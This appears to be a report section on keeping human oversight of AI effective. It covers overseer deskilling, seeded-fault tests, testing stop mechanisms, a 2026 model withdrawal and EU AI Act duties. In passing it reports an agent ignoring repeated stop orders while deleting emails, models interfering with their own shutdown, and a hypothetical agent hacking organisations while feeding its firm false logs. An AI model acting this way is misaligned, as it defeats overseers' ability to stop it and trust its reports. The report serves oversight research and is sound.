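An afternoon-long experiment can measure lapses of attention, but not whether people lose a skill over months of relying on a system. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

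*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether an examination used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

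The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

#### Objections to the Polish study

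The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

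Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. In their view, this is harmful only if the institution does not preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

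A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
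| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. The Polish situation is more relevant to takeover, because overseers have to take over from a system they have been using until that moment. If performance recovers after some weeks of unaided work, those weeks still count as part of the recovery time.

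### Why gradual degradation is harder for people

Reviewers judge an output partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. If a model's summaries of medical records leave out slightly more each month, a reviewer who has read hundreds of them may come to see the omissions as normal. A monitor whose baseline is recalculated from recent data has the same problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends clear standards for what counts as a problem and records that let overseers trace changes. None of the experiments above tested whether people's standards drift this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

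The overseer's skill may also decline while the system degrades, and the two declines can hide each other. Suppose staff at the claims office review every decision. At first the model misroutes 200 of 10,000 claims a month, and reviewers catch 60% of them, or 120. A year later it misroutes 300, but the reviewers have become less careful and catch only 40%, which is again 120. A manager who looked only at the number of corrections would see no change, although the number of misrouted claims that get through has risen from 80 to 180 a month.

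By the time someone recognises a slow decline, staff may no longer be able to take over. In the previous section's example of a steadily rising error rate, the alarm came after 26 months. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job with the model, more than a third of the staff will never have done the job unaided by then. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the basic skills they need to intervene. Aircraft certification can measure a pilot's reaction in seconds because it assumes the pilot can fly, but staff who have only worked with the model may lack the equivalent skill.

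Training on overseers' approval could make this worse, much as training on users' ratings seems to have done in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions on its own) could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not measure this risk.

### Checklists or empirical tests

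Langer and colleagues (2025) contrast checklists with empirical tests of oversight. One of their example checklist items is that someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much. The doctors who had taken the 20-hour course could presumably have ticked that box, and planted errors still misled them. Checklists are cheap and two auditors will usually agree on the answers, but an overseer who would miss the fault can still pass the checklist.

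A longer list could specify the overseer's qualifications or the maximum length of a shift, but Langer and colleagues see no natural end to such requirements. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

Empirical tests need people who can design and interpret experiments, and small companies may not have them. A single experiment may not provide enough evidence, and Langer and colleagues think reliable requirements might have to rest on meta-analyses, which combine many studies. What to test depends on the job. An overseer of self-driving vehicles has to stay vigilant for hours, while someone who oversees a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning. Some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several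 definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

Testing fits the purpose of the requirement better than a checklist does. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on human oversight of automated decisions, defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An auditor could combine the two by adding a measured result to the checklist, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught in the last quarter. The company would still have to pay for testing, but it could spread the cost over ordinary working days.

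### Does a duty of oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that there is little evidence that people can do the oversight these policies require. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that critics such as Green fear oversight may mainly legitimise imperfect systems. An agency can defend a system with known flaws by saying that a person checks its decisions, even if that person rarely catches anything. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that the system's designers or the organisation caused.

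Organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to make better decisions than people, and then appoint people to correct it. In one trial described by Sánchez, doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, had a median score of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. Access to it hardly helped the doctors, possibly because they could not tell when to accept its advice. The trial involved only 50 doctors and six written cases.

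*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites studies in which operators identified errors made by automated systems, and designs that make the operators' task easier. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This produced more accurate decisions on some tasks. The paper finds the overall evidence mixed.

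The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is also encouraging. Among almost 106,000 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can easily check its output, for instance by looking at a marked area of an image. But the trial did not compare the readers with the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the human check contributed.

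These replies show that oversight can work for some tasks, which is compatible with Green's demand for evidence in each case. That demand is particularly hard to meet for gradual degradation, because the studies in which operators caught errors mostly concern errors visible in a single output.

### Testing overseers with seeded faults

An organisation can gather its own evidence by planting faults and counting how many its overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such faults "canaries" and suggest that overseers who miss them should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

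The number of seeded faults required depends on the detection rate the organisation wants to demonstrate. If overseers catch each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch all *n* is *pⁿ*. If their detection rate is 90% or lower, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 faults therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 faults, the chance could be as high as 5.2%, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

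| Detection rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if overseers miss none | Faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good overseers can fail such a test. A team with a true detection rate of 97% has only a 41% chance of catching all 29 faults. An organisation that wants to pass reliably should plan a larger test that allows some misses, and fix its size beforehand. If it instead repeats the 29-fault test until the team passes, the result no longer supports the claim.

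The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every fault. A pooled result gives only the team's average, so one weak reviewer can go unnoticed among several good ones.

It is hard to decide how often to plant faults. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 claims a day and the office plants a fault in 1% of them. Testing that person with 29 faults would take 58 working days. At 10%, the test would take about six days, but faults would then be much more common than usual, and reviewers who see many faults have good reason to flag claims more readily. The faster test would probably overstate how well they catch faults in normal work. The office also has to remove the planted faults before anyone acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

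Seeded faults can also help correct the misleading count of 120 corrections a month. If reviewers catch 60% of seeded faults, 120 corrections suggest 200 misrouted claims, or 300 if they catch only 40%. With 100 seeded faults and a catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin on the catch rate is about 10 percentage points either way, so the real number of misrouted claims could be from about 170 to 240. The estimate also assumes that seeded faults are as hard to spot as real ones, but testers can only plant errors they already recognise as errors, and the subtlest real ones may be harder to spot.

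#### When the fault is a trend

A perfect score on 29 bad claims shows that reviewers can spot a bad claim, but not that they would notice if bad claims became 50% more common. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors find 18 in every 1,000 claims when the error rate is 2%, and 27 when it is 3%. They have done their job well in both cases, but nobody will recognise the decline unless someone compares the totals. Some trends contain no individual errors; for example, if a model gradually sends more borderline claims to a clinician, each referral may be defensible while the queue of waiting patients keeps growing.

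To test whether reviewers can recognise a trend, the tester has to seed one, for example by adding slightly more errors each month. Each trend counts as one trial, however many errors it contains. Demonstrating a 90% detection rate would take 29 trends. If each lasted six months, one team would need more than 14 years to complete them in sequence. Compressing six months into a day makes the test practical, but also makes the change easier to notice and leaves out the slow shift in what reviewers regard as normal.

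### Practice, rotation and role separation

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to keep overseers capable, including regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and separating oversight from any interest in the outcome, but they do not test them. They consider the objection that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The Norwegian colonoscopy results give the objection some support, at least for a skill that doctors go back to using regularly.

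Practising without AI is the most direct way to preserve the ability to take over, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it. The Polish study suggests it may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than most organisations would schedule as practice, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Either something other than the AI caused the drop, or unaided work alone did not protect their skills. Organisations should therefore measure performance during practice, not just hours. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest auditing performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators.

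The claims office could use its monthly audit to keep staff in practice. Staff would decide the 100 sampled claims before seeing the model's recommendations, which would also give the office a reference that the model had not influenced. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers record their own view first, so that the AI doesn't sway them. If staff disagreed with the model more often, the office would still have to find out whether the model or the staff had become worse.

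Rotating overseers gives them a rest from monitoring and may bring in someone who has not become used to the system's recent errors. But a person who oversees the system for only a month at a time cannot remember how it performed a year ago. Rotation could therefore make gradual degradation harder to recognise unless each overseer leaves records and examples for the next.

Role separation means that the person who approves an output should not benefit from approving it. For example, a claims manager with a target for fast payments has a reason to explain away a rise in errors. Separation helps more with the decision to intervene than with recognising a failure, and it has drawbacks. An overseer who never handles claims may lose touch with the work, and dividing responsibility can leave nobody feeling responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to a hiring system with two designated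 overseers and found a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. The office should therefore name one person who must act on a confirmed decline, and give that person the authority to stop the model even if payments slow down.

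## Whether the stop works and what state it leaves behind

Giving one person the authority to stop a declining model achieves little if the stop fails when that person uses it. Even a stop that works may leave patients waiting and thousands of wrong decisions in the files. Safety engineers have an established way to test the stop, but correcting what the system did before the stop is harder, especially after a slow decline.

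### Testing a stop that almost nobody uses

A chemical plant may have a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The valve can stand idle for years, and if it sticks open, nobody notices until the pressure rises. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates safe failures, which may stop the plant for no reason, from dangerous ones, which may prevent the safety system from working when needed. A dangerous failure is "undetected" if the system's own diagnostics do not reveal it. Software can fail this way too, for example if an emergency shutdown script uses an expired password.

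The remedy is a proof test, a periodic test that reveals whether a rarely used safety function still works. At the plant, staff might close the valve on purpose once a year. Between tests, the chance that it has failed unnoticed keeps growing. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and staff test every *T* hours, the chance is close to zero just after a test and about λ × *T* just before the next one. The plant could need the valve at any moment in between, so engineers use the average, which Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, gives for a single device:

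*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2*

A stop with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 10^-6 per hour would fail this way about once in 114 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044, so it would fail about once in 230 attempts to use it. With a test every five years, the probability is 0.022, or about once in 46.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The bands below apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year.

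| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Test interval that puts the example stop in this band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Five years (0.022) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One year (0.0044) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | One month (0.00037) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | One week (0.000084) |

The level also depends on how engineers designed and developed the system, so weekly testing alone cannot turn a mediocre valve into a level 4 safety function.

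#### What a test can miss

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. Control Global's *SIS* (2018) explains that many tests do not, and that approval agencies often put the coverage of a recommended test below 100%. Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of hidden failures and the rest remain undetected until the plant replaces the device after ten years. The average probability is then 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.012, which lowers the stop from level 2 to level 1 even if staff run every yearly test.

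Some failures appear only in a real emergency. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats these "test independent failures" as a separate category. A company that tests its shutdown script at night, on a copy of the system with no users, could easily miss a failure that occurs only under full load.

A second stop helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. For two devices, either of which is enough, Green's formula gives an average probability of λ² × *T*² / 3 that both fail when needed, or 0.000026 with yearly tests. But if 5% of failures disable both devices, the probability rises to about 0.00024, more than nine times as high. HSE recommends reducing such shared failures by using different technologies, separate utilities and separate maintenance. Two off switches that both depend on the company's login service offer little more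 protection than one if that service fails.

The formula covers random hardware faults, but a software stop is more likely to break because somebody changed something. Suppose the claims office updates its software every week, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the stop without anyone noticing. With yearly tests, the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.026. A test after every update would find the fault almost at once, so a software stop should be tested after each change as well as at regular intervals.

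How much a reliable stop matters depends on earlier steps, such as whether overseers recognise the decline in time. If they do so in half of all cases, testing the stop every year instead of every five raises the chance of a successful shutdown only from 48.9% to 49.8%. If they recognise 99% of faults, as they might with abrupt ones, the same change cuts failed interventions by more than half, from 3.2% to 1.4%. When degradation is gradual, spending on a more reliable switch will usually achieve less than spending on noticing the decline.

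### What stopping an AI service means

An AI service can stop in several ways. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that no single button can shut off a powerful AI system, because it runs across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

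The table applies six forms of stop to the claims model, assuming that 3% of its decisions are wrong.

| Form of stop | Effect | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | No new claims enter the model | Claims it has already accepted, and payments waiting to go out |
| Throttle | The model handles 1,000 claims a month instead of 10,000 | The same error rate, so 30 misrouted claims a month instead of 300 |
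| Disable a function | The model can't send claims straight to payment | Its recommendations, which staff may keep following |
| Revoke credentials | The model can't log in to the payment system | The model itself, sessions already open, and any login that nobody has listed |
| Return to an older version | March's version replaces June's | The whole service, with the older version's own faults |
| Cut the power | The machines at one site stop | Copies at other sites, and any machine with backup power |

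An auditor who times a shutdown should keep the clock running until the last output has taken effect. If the model approves payments all day and the bank sends them at midnight, stopping the model at 6 p.m. does not stop the payments it has already approved. Staff would also have to hold those payments.

Telling an AI agent to stop is much weaker than any of these measures, because the instruction works only if the agent follows it. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that kept deleting emails in bulk after Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making agents behave, repeatedly told it to stop. Yue had to cut it off by other means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which some AI models interfered with their own shutdown in tests. A stop should therefore act on something outside the model, such as its access to other systems or the machines it runs on.

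### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough to rely on it as a stop, even though no software seems able to block a power cut. The paper covers systems that have escaped their operators' control and leaves out ordinary failures, because those have an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

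The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or user of the system monitors it.
2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects the system from networks or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to cut its connections.
6. The authorities or a utility disconnect the site from the grid.

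Every step in the escalation can fail. For example, the developer can shut down its own copies of a model but not copies on machines it does not control, and an operator may refuse to act until a court orders it to. Disconnecting a site from the grid comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response.

The main obstacle to cutting the power is legal. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), US grid rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. The authorities would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it could be running at many more sites, including smaller and less visible ones.

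Even if the authorities cut the power in time, the site might keep running on its own supply. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and switched to backup power. Grid faults routinely trigger this switch. On 22 July 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of demand, mostly from data centres, dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. The local utility, Dominion Energy, told reporters that it had not disconnected anyone. In a statement quoted in The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, it said the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power after a transmission line fault. The loss of demand also disturbed voltages far beyond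 Virginia, so deliberately disconnecting several large sites could affect people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to moderately dangerous systems on identifiable machines, accepting that in a national catastrophe officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. In their main example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while feeding the firm false logs. Here too the trouble builds up with no fast failure signal, and one reason the paper gives for why the earlier rungs might fail is that people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out that decision.

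Cutting the power would be a poor way to stop the claims model, even if it were easy, because it would also shut down every other service on the same machines and would leave the model's past decisions unchanged.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 provided a real test of a sudden stop. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order, an export control directive, cited national security authorities and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own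 staff.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a method Amazon researchers had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but disputed the decision, arguing that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

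#### Why everyone lost access, and how fast

The order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can limit a stop to certain people or cases only if it can identify them. The claims office would have the same problem if it wanted to stop the model only for rural clinics but its records didn't show which clinics were rural.

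The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5 by running a script that sent it a short message about once a minute. The last success came just before 9:58 p.m. and the first failure at 9:59 p.m., about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Other users may have lost access earlier or later. The cutoff he recorded was still much faster than OpenAI's 24-hour reversal of the GPT-4o update, although OpenAI also had to put another version in the model's place.

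#### What happened to dependent users

The error message Willison received recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was still available. A person could read this and switch, but a program that called Fable 5 by name would fail unless its developers had set a fallback. The National Law Review advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour, because they may not know which of their tools call a particular model.

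Some fallback models were about to become unavailable. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), from the unofficial newsletter Claude Marketplaces, lists 15 June as the date requests to two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, would start to return errors. A customer who had kept one of them as a backup for Fable 5 would have lost both Fable 5 and the backup within three days.

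On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

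The episode is good evidence that a large provider can withdraw a model from all its users in an evening, but it provides little evidence about stopping a system after a slow decline. The letter gave Anthropic an exact moment to act, so nobody had to recognise a decline. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most users could presumably go back to what they had done the week before. The order also gave nobody a reason to recheck the model's earlier answers.

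### Going back after a slow decline

OpenAI knew which version of GPT-4o to restore because the problem began with an update. After a gradual decline, a company may not know which earlier version worked well, or whether restoring one would help. If the claims model is declining because clinics changed their forms, every earlier version will misread the new forms too.

The office can find out by running January's version on a sample of today's claims. If January's version misroutes 2% of them and the current version misroutes 3%, something in the system changed, and restoring January's version should help. If both misroute 3%, the claims have changed, and the office needs a new model or more staff. This comparison requires a working copy of the old version with its settings, its standing instructions and any data it looked up. A company that rents its model may find that the provider has retired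 the old version.

Wrong decisions stay in the records after the right version is restored. Clerks may treat those decisions as precedents, and the office may use them to train the next model. Random mistakes in training data partly cancel out, but a model that misreads one form makes the same mistake every time. The next model would learn that misreading as the right answer. If auditors then compared the new model with the old records, the two would agree. The records can't serve as a trusted reference until someone corrects them or marks the affected period.

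#### Dating the onset

To know which decisions to review, the office has to estimate when the decline began. It could proceed as follows:

1. Stop deleting anything. Keep inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and audit results. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass safeguards, but an office with the same limit could not examine a decline that began six months ago.
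2. Make a first estimate from existing audits. With a CUSUM chart, this is the last time the running total stood at zero before the alarm.
3. Check more old claims from around that date, using reviewers who can't see the model's decisions.
4. Compare the likely period with a log of changes to the model, the forms, the payment rules and the staff. Where a change to the model falls within it, run the versions from before and after the change on the same claims.
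5. Start the review at the early end of the likely period, because the best single estimate has a substantial chance of being too late.

The third step matters because the first estimate is very rough. For an abrupt rise from 2% to 3%, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about 2,400 checked claims either way. An office that has checked 100 claims a month would know the date of the rise only to within about two years either way. But an investigator, unlike a monitor, doesn't have to wait for claims to arrive and can check as many stored ones as the budget allows. Checking 1,000 claims from each month would shrink the margin to between two and three months.

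Searching by halves requires fewer checks. The office picks the middle month of the suspect period, decides whether its error rate was closer to 2% or 3%, and repeats this in the half that must contain the change. Classifying one month with a 5% chance of error either way needs about 2,600 checks. A two-year period takes five rounds, or about 13,000 checks, compared with 24,000 for checking 1,000 claims in every month. But a wrong answer in an early round sends the search into the wrong half.

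If the error rate rose steadily, no single date separates good decisions from bad ones. The office has to choose a limit, such as an error rate a quarter of a percentage point above normal, and start the review from the date the estimated rate first passed it.

#### Reviewing past decisions

A decline that stays within its harm budget can still leave many decisions to review. In the earlier example with a budget of 1,000 excess errors, the model made about 100,000 decisions between when its error rate rose to 3% and the shutdown. About 3,000 of them were wrong, and nobody can tell the 1,000 excess errors from the 2,000 that the model would have made anyway. One person reviewing 50 claims a day would need 2,000 working days to check all 100,000.

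The office can shorten the list by running a repaired model on the same 100,000 claims and reviewing only those where the two models disagree. If the repaired model gets the same 2% of claims wrong as the model did before it degraded, there will be 1,000 disagreements. If its mistakes are unrelated to the degraded model's, there will be about 4,900. The review would take between 20 and 98 working days, but it would miss every claim that both models got wrong.

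The office can also start with the claims where errors are concentrated. If rural clinics submitted a tenth of the claims and their error rate was 12%, reviewing those 10,000 claims would cover 1,200 of the 3,000 errors. The office can then estimate how many errors remain from a random sample of the other 90,000 claims. If 20 of 1,000 sampled claims were wrong, the 95% range is about 1,000 to 2,600 remaining errors.

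Staff should correct the errors on the list in order of urgency. A wrong decision that still has a patient waiting for treatment should come before a small payment that the insurer made by mistake. For each error, staff also need to find where the output went, such as a letter, a medical file or a training set, and correct it there. They can do this only if the system recorded where it sent its outputs.

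### Whether the fallback can carry the work

Whoever takes over has to handle the normal volume of work. Suppose each member of staff can decide 1,000 claims a month, and the office needs ten people to replace the model but has kept only four. After a full shutdown, the queue grows by 6,000 claims a month. After two months it holds 12,000, which is three months' work for all four. The same four people would also have to review the old decisions.

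Stopping the model could then do more harm than leaving it on. At an error rate of 3%, it misroutes 100 more claims a month than before, while a full shutdown adds 6,000 people a month to the queue. The office might reasonably give its staff the 4,000 claims where a mistake would be most serious and leave the rest to the model until a replacement is ready. An overseer who knows that a shutdown will only make the queue grow also has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before ordering one.

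Like the stuck valve, a fallback can fail with no visible effect while the main system is running. People leave, those who remain may lose their skills, and written procedures may refer to screens that no longer exist. An older model kept in reserve can stop working when someone changes the format of the data it reads.

Fallbacks therefore need proof tests of their own. The office could switch the model off for one day each quarter, give staff the full day's claims, and count how many they finish and how many they get right. With 500 claims a day and four people who can each decide 50, the test would show that the office can handle only 40% of the load. A one-day test would not show whether staff could keep up that pace for two months, so the office should also work out how quickly it could hire and train more people. If the gap is too large, it can keep more trained staff or give the model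 a smaller share of the claims.

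## What laws and standards require, and which failures would trigger them

A company's legal duties determine whether it has to test its shutdown mechanism and its fallback. Many of those duties start with an event, such as an alert or an incident, which a slow decline may never produce. The relevant questions for each law or standard are therefore whether a rise in errors from 2% to 3% would trigger the duty and what evidence would show that a company had complied.

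### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, and systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. A private insurer's model for routing claims might fit neither description. Suppose the claims office works for a public health scheme, which would probably make its model high-risk.

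The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | Who | Would a slow rise in errors trigger it? | Likely evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a): enable overseers to detect and address unexpected performance | Provider | It applies from the start, but overseers must know what performance to expect | Instructions, displays, training material |
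| Article 14(4)(e): enable overseers to stop the system in a safe state | Provider | It applies from the start | A demonstration of the stop |
| Article 26: monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk | Deployer | Monitoring applies from the start; suspension only once somebody has noticed the rise and judged it a risk | Monitoring records, logs, names of overseers |
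| Article 72: collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Provider | It applies from the start | A monitoring plan and its results |
| Article 73: report serious incidents | Provider | Only if somebody links the rise to a serious harm, such as a death | Incident reports |

#### What counts as unexpected performance

Article 14 comes closest to covering gradual degradation in requiring that overseers be able to monitor a system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A model that misroutes 3% of claims instead of 2% has no obvious anomaly or dysfunction, but its performance could count as unexpected if someone had recorded the expected performance beforehand.

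Article 15 helps because it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the provider of the claims model declares an error rate of 2%, a rise to 3% departs from that figure. If it declares "below 5%", the error rate can climb from 2% to almost 5%, adding nearly 300 misrouted claims a month, without breaching the declared limit. A cautious provider therefore has a reason to declare a figure that the model will easily meet, which makes the figure less useful for detecting a decline.

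The duty is also only to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", not to guarantee that they succeed. To notice a slow decline, overseers need totals over time as well as a clear screen and a good manual, but a provider could argue that the screen and manual are enough.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that shows how a regulator might approach this. For Article 14(4)(a), the guide refers readers to its advice on explaining a system's capabilities and limits, but doesn't explain how to find an anomaly. A more useful worked example in the guide concerns a system that predicts social exclusion to decide which families receive aid. It says the officials in charge should be able to see how accurate the predictions turned out to be. Such a display could reveal a slow decline, provided that officials learn the outcomes and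 the system's own decisions don't determine which outcomes they learn.

To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests building in a "forced error mode" that tests whether users rely too much on the system. This is a form of fault seeding, so it tests whether overseers catch single errors rather than trends.

#### The stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system or interrupt it through a stop button or "a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An auditor can press the button to check that the system halts, but it is harder to check that the state is safe, because the article does not define a safe state for a system that makes decisions about people.

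If a safe state means only that the model has stopped producing decisions, the claims office complies even if four people then face ten people's work. If it also means that patients do not wait months for an answer, compliance depends on staffing, which the provider does not control. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of the claims model could therefore tell the office to keep enough trained staff to replace it. But a provider that wants to sell a labour-saving product has little incentive to insist on a large reserve of staff.

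Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An auditor can check that the records name two people, but cannot tell from the names alone whether the second person looked independently.

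#### Monitoring after launch

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A slow decline triggers these last duties only once someone detects it, so a deployer that measures little will rarely have reason to think the system presents a risk.

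Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. In the earlier example of a steadily rising error rate, the alarm came after 26 months. An office that kept its logs for only six months would have lost those from the first 20 months of the decline, including much of the evidence it needs to determine when the decline began and which patients were affected.

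Article 72, on post-market monitoring, fits gradual degradation best. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. This duty applies even if no incident has occurred. The provider must describe its monitoring method in a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

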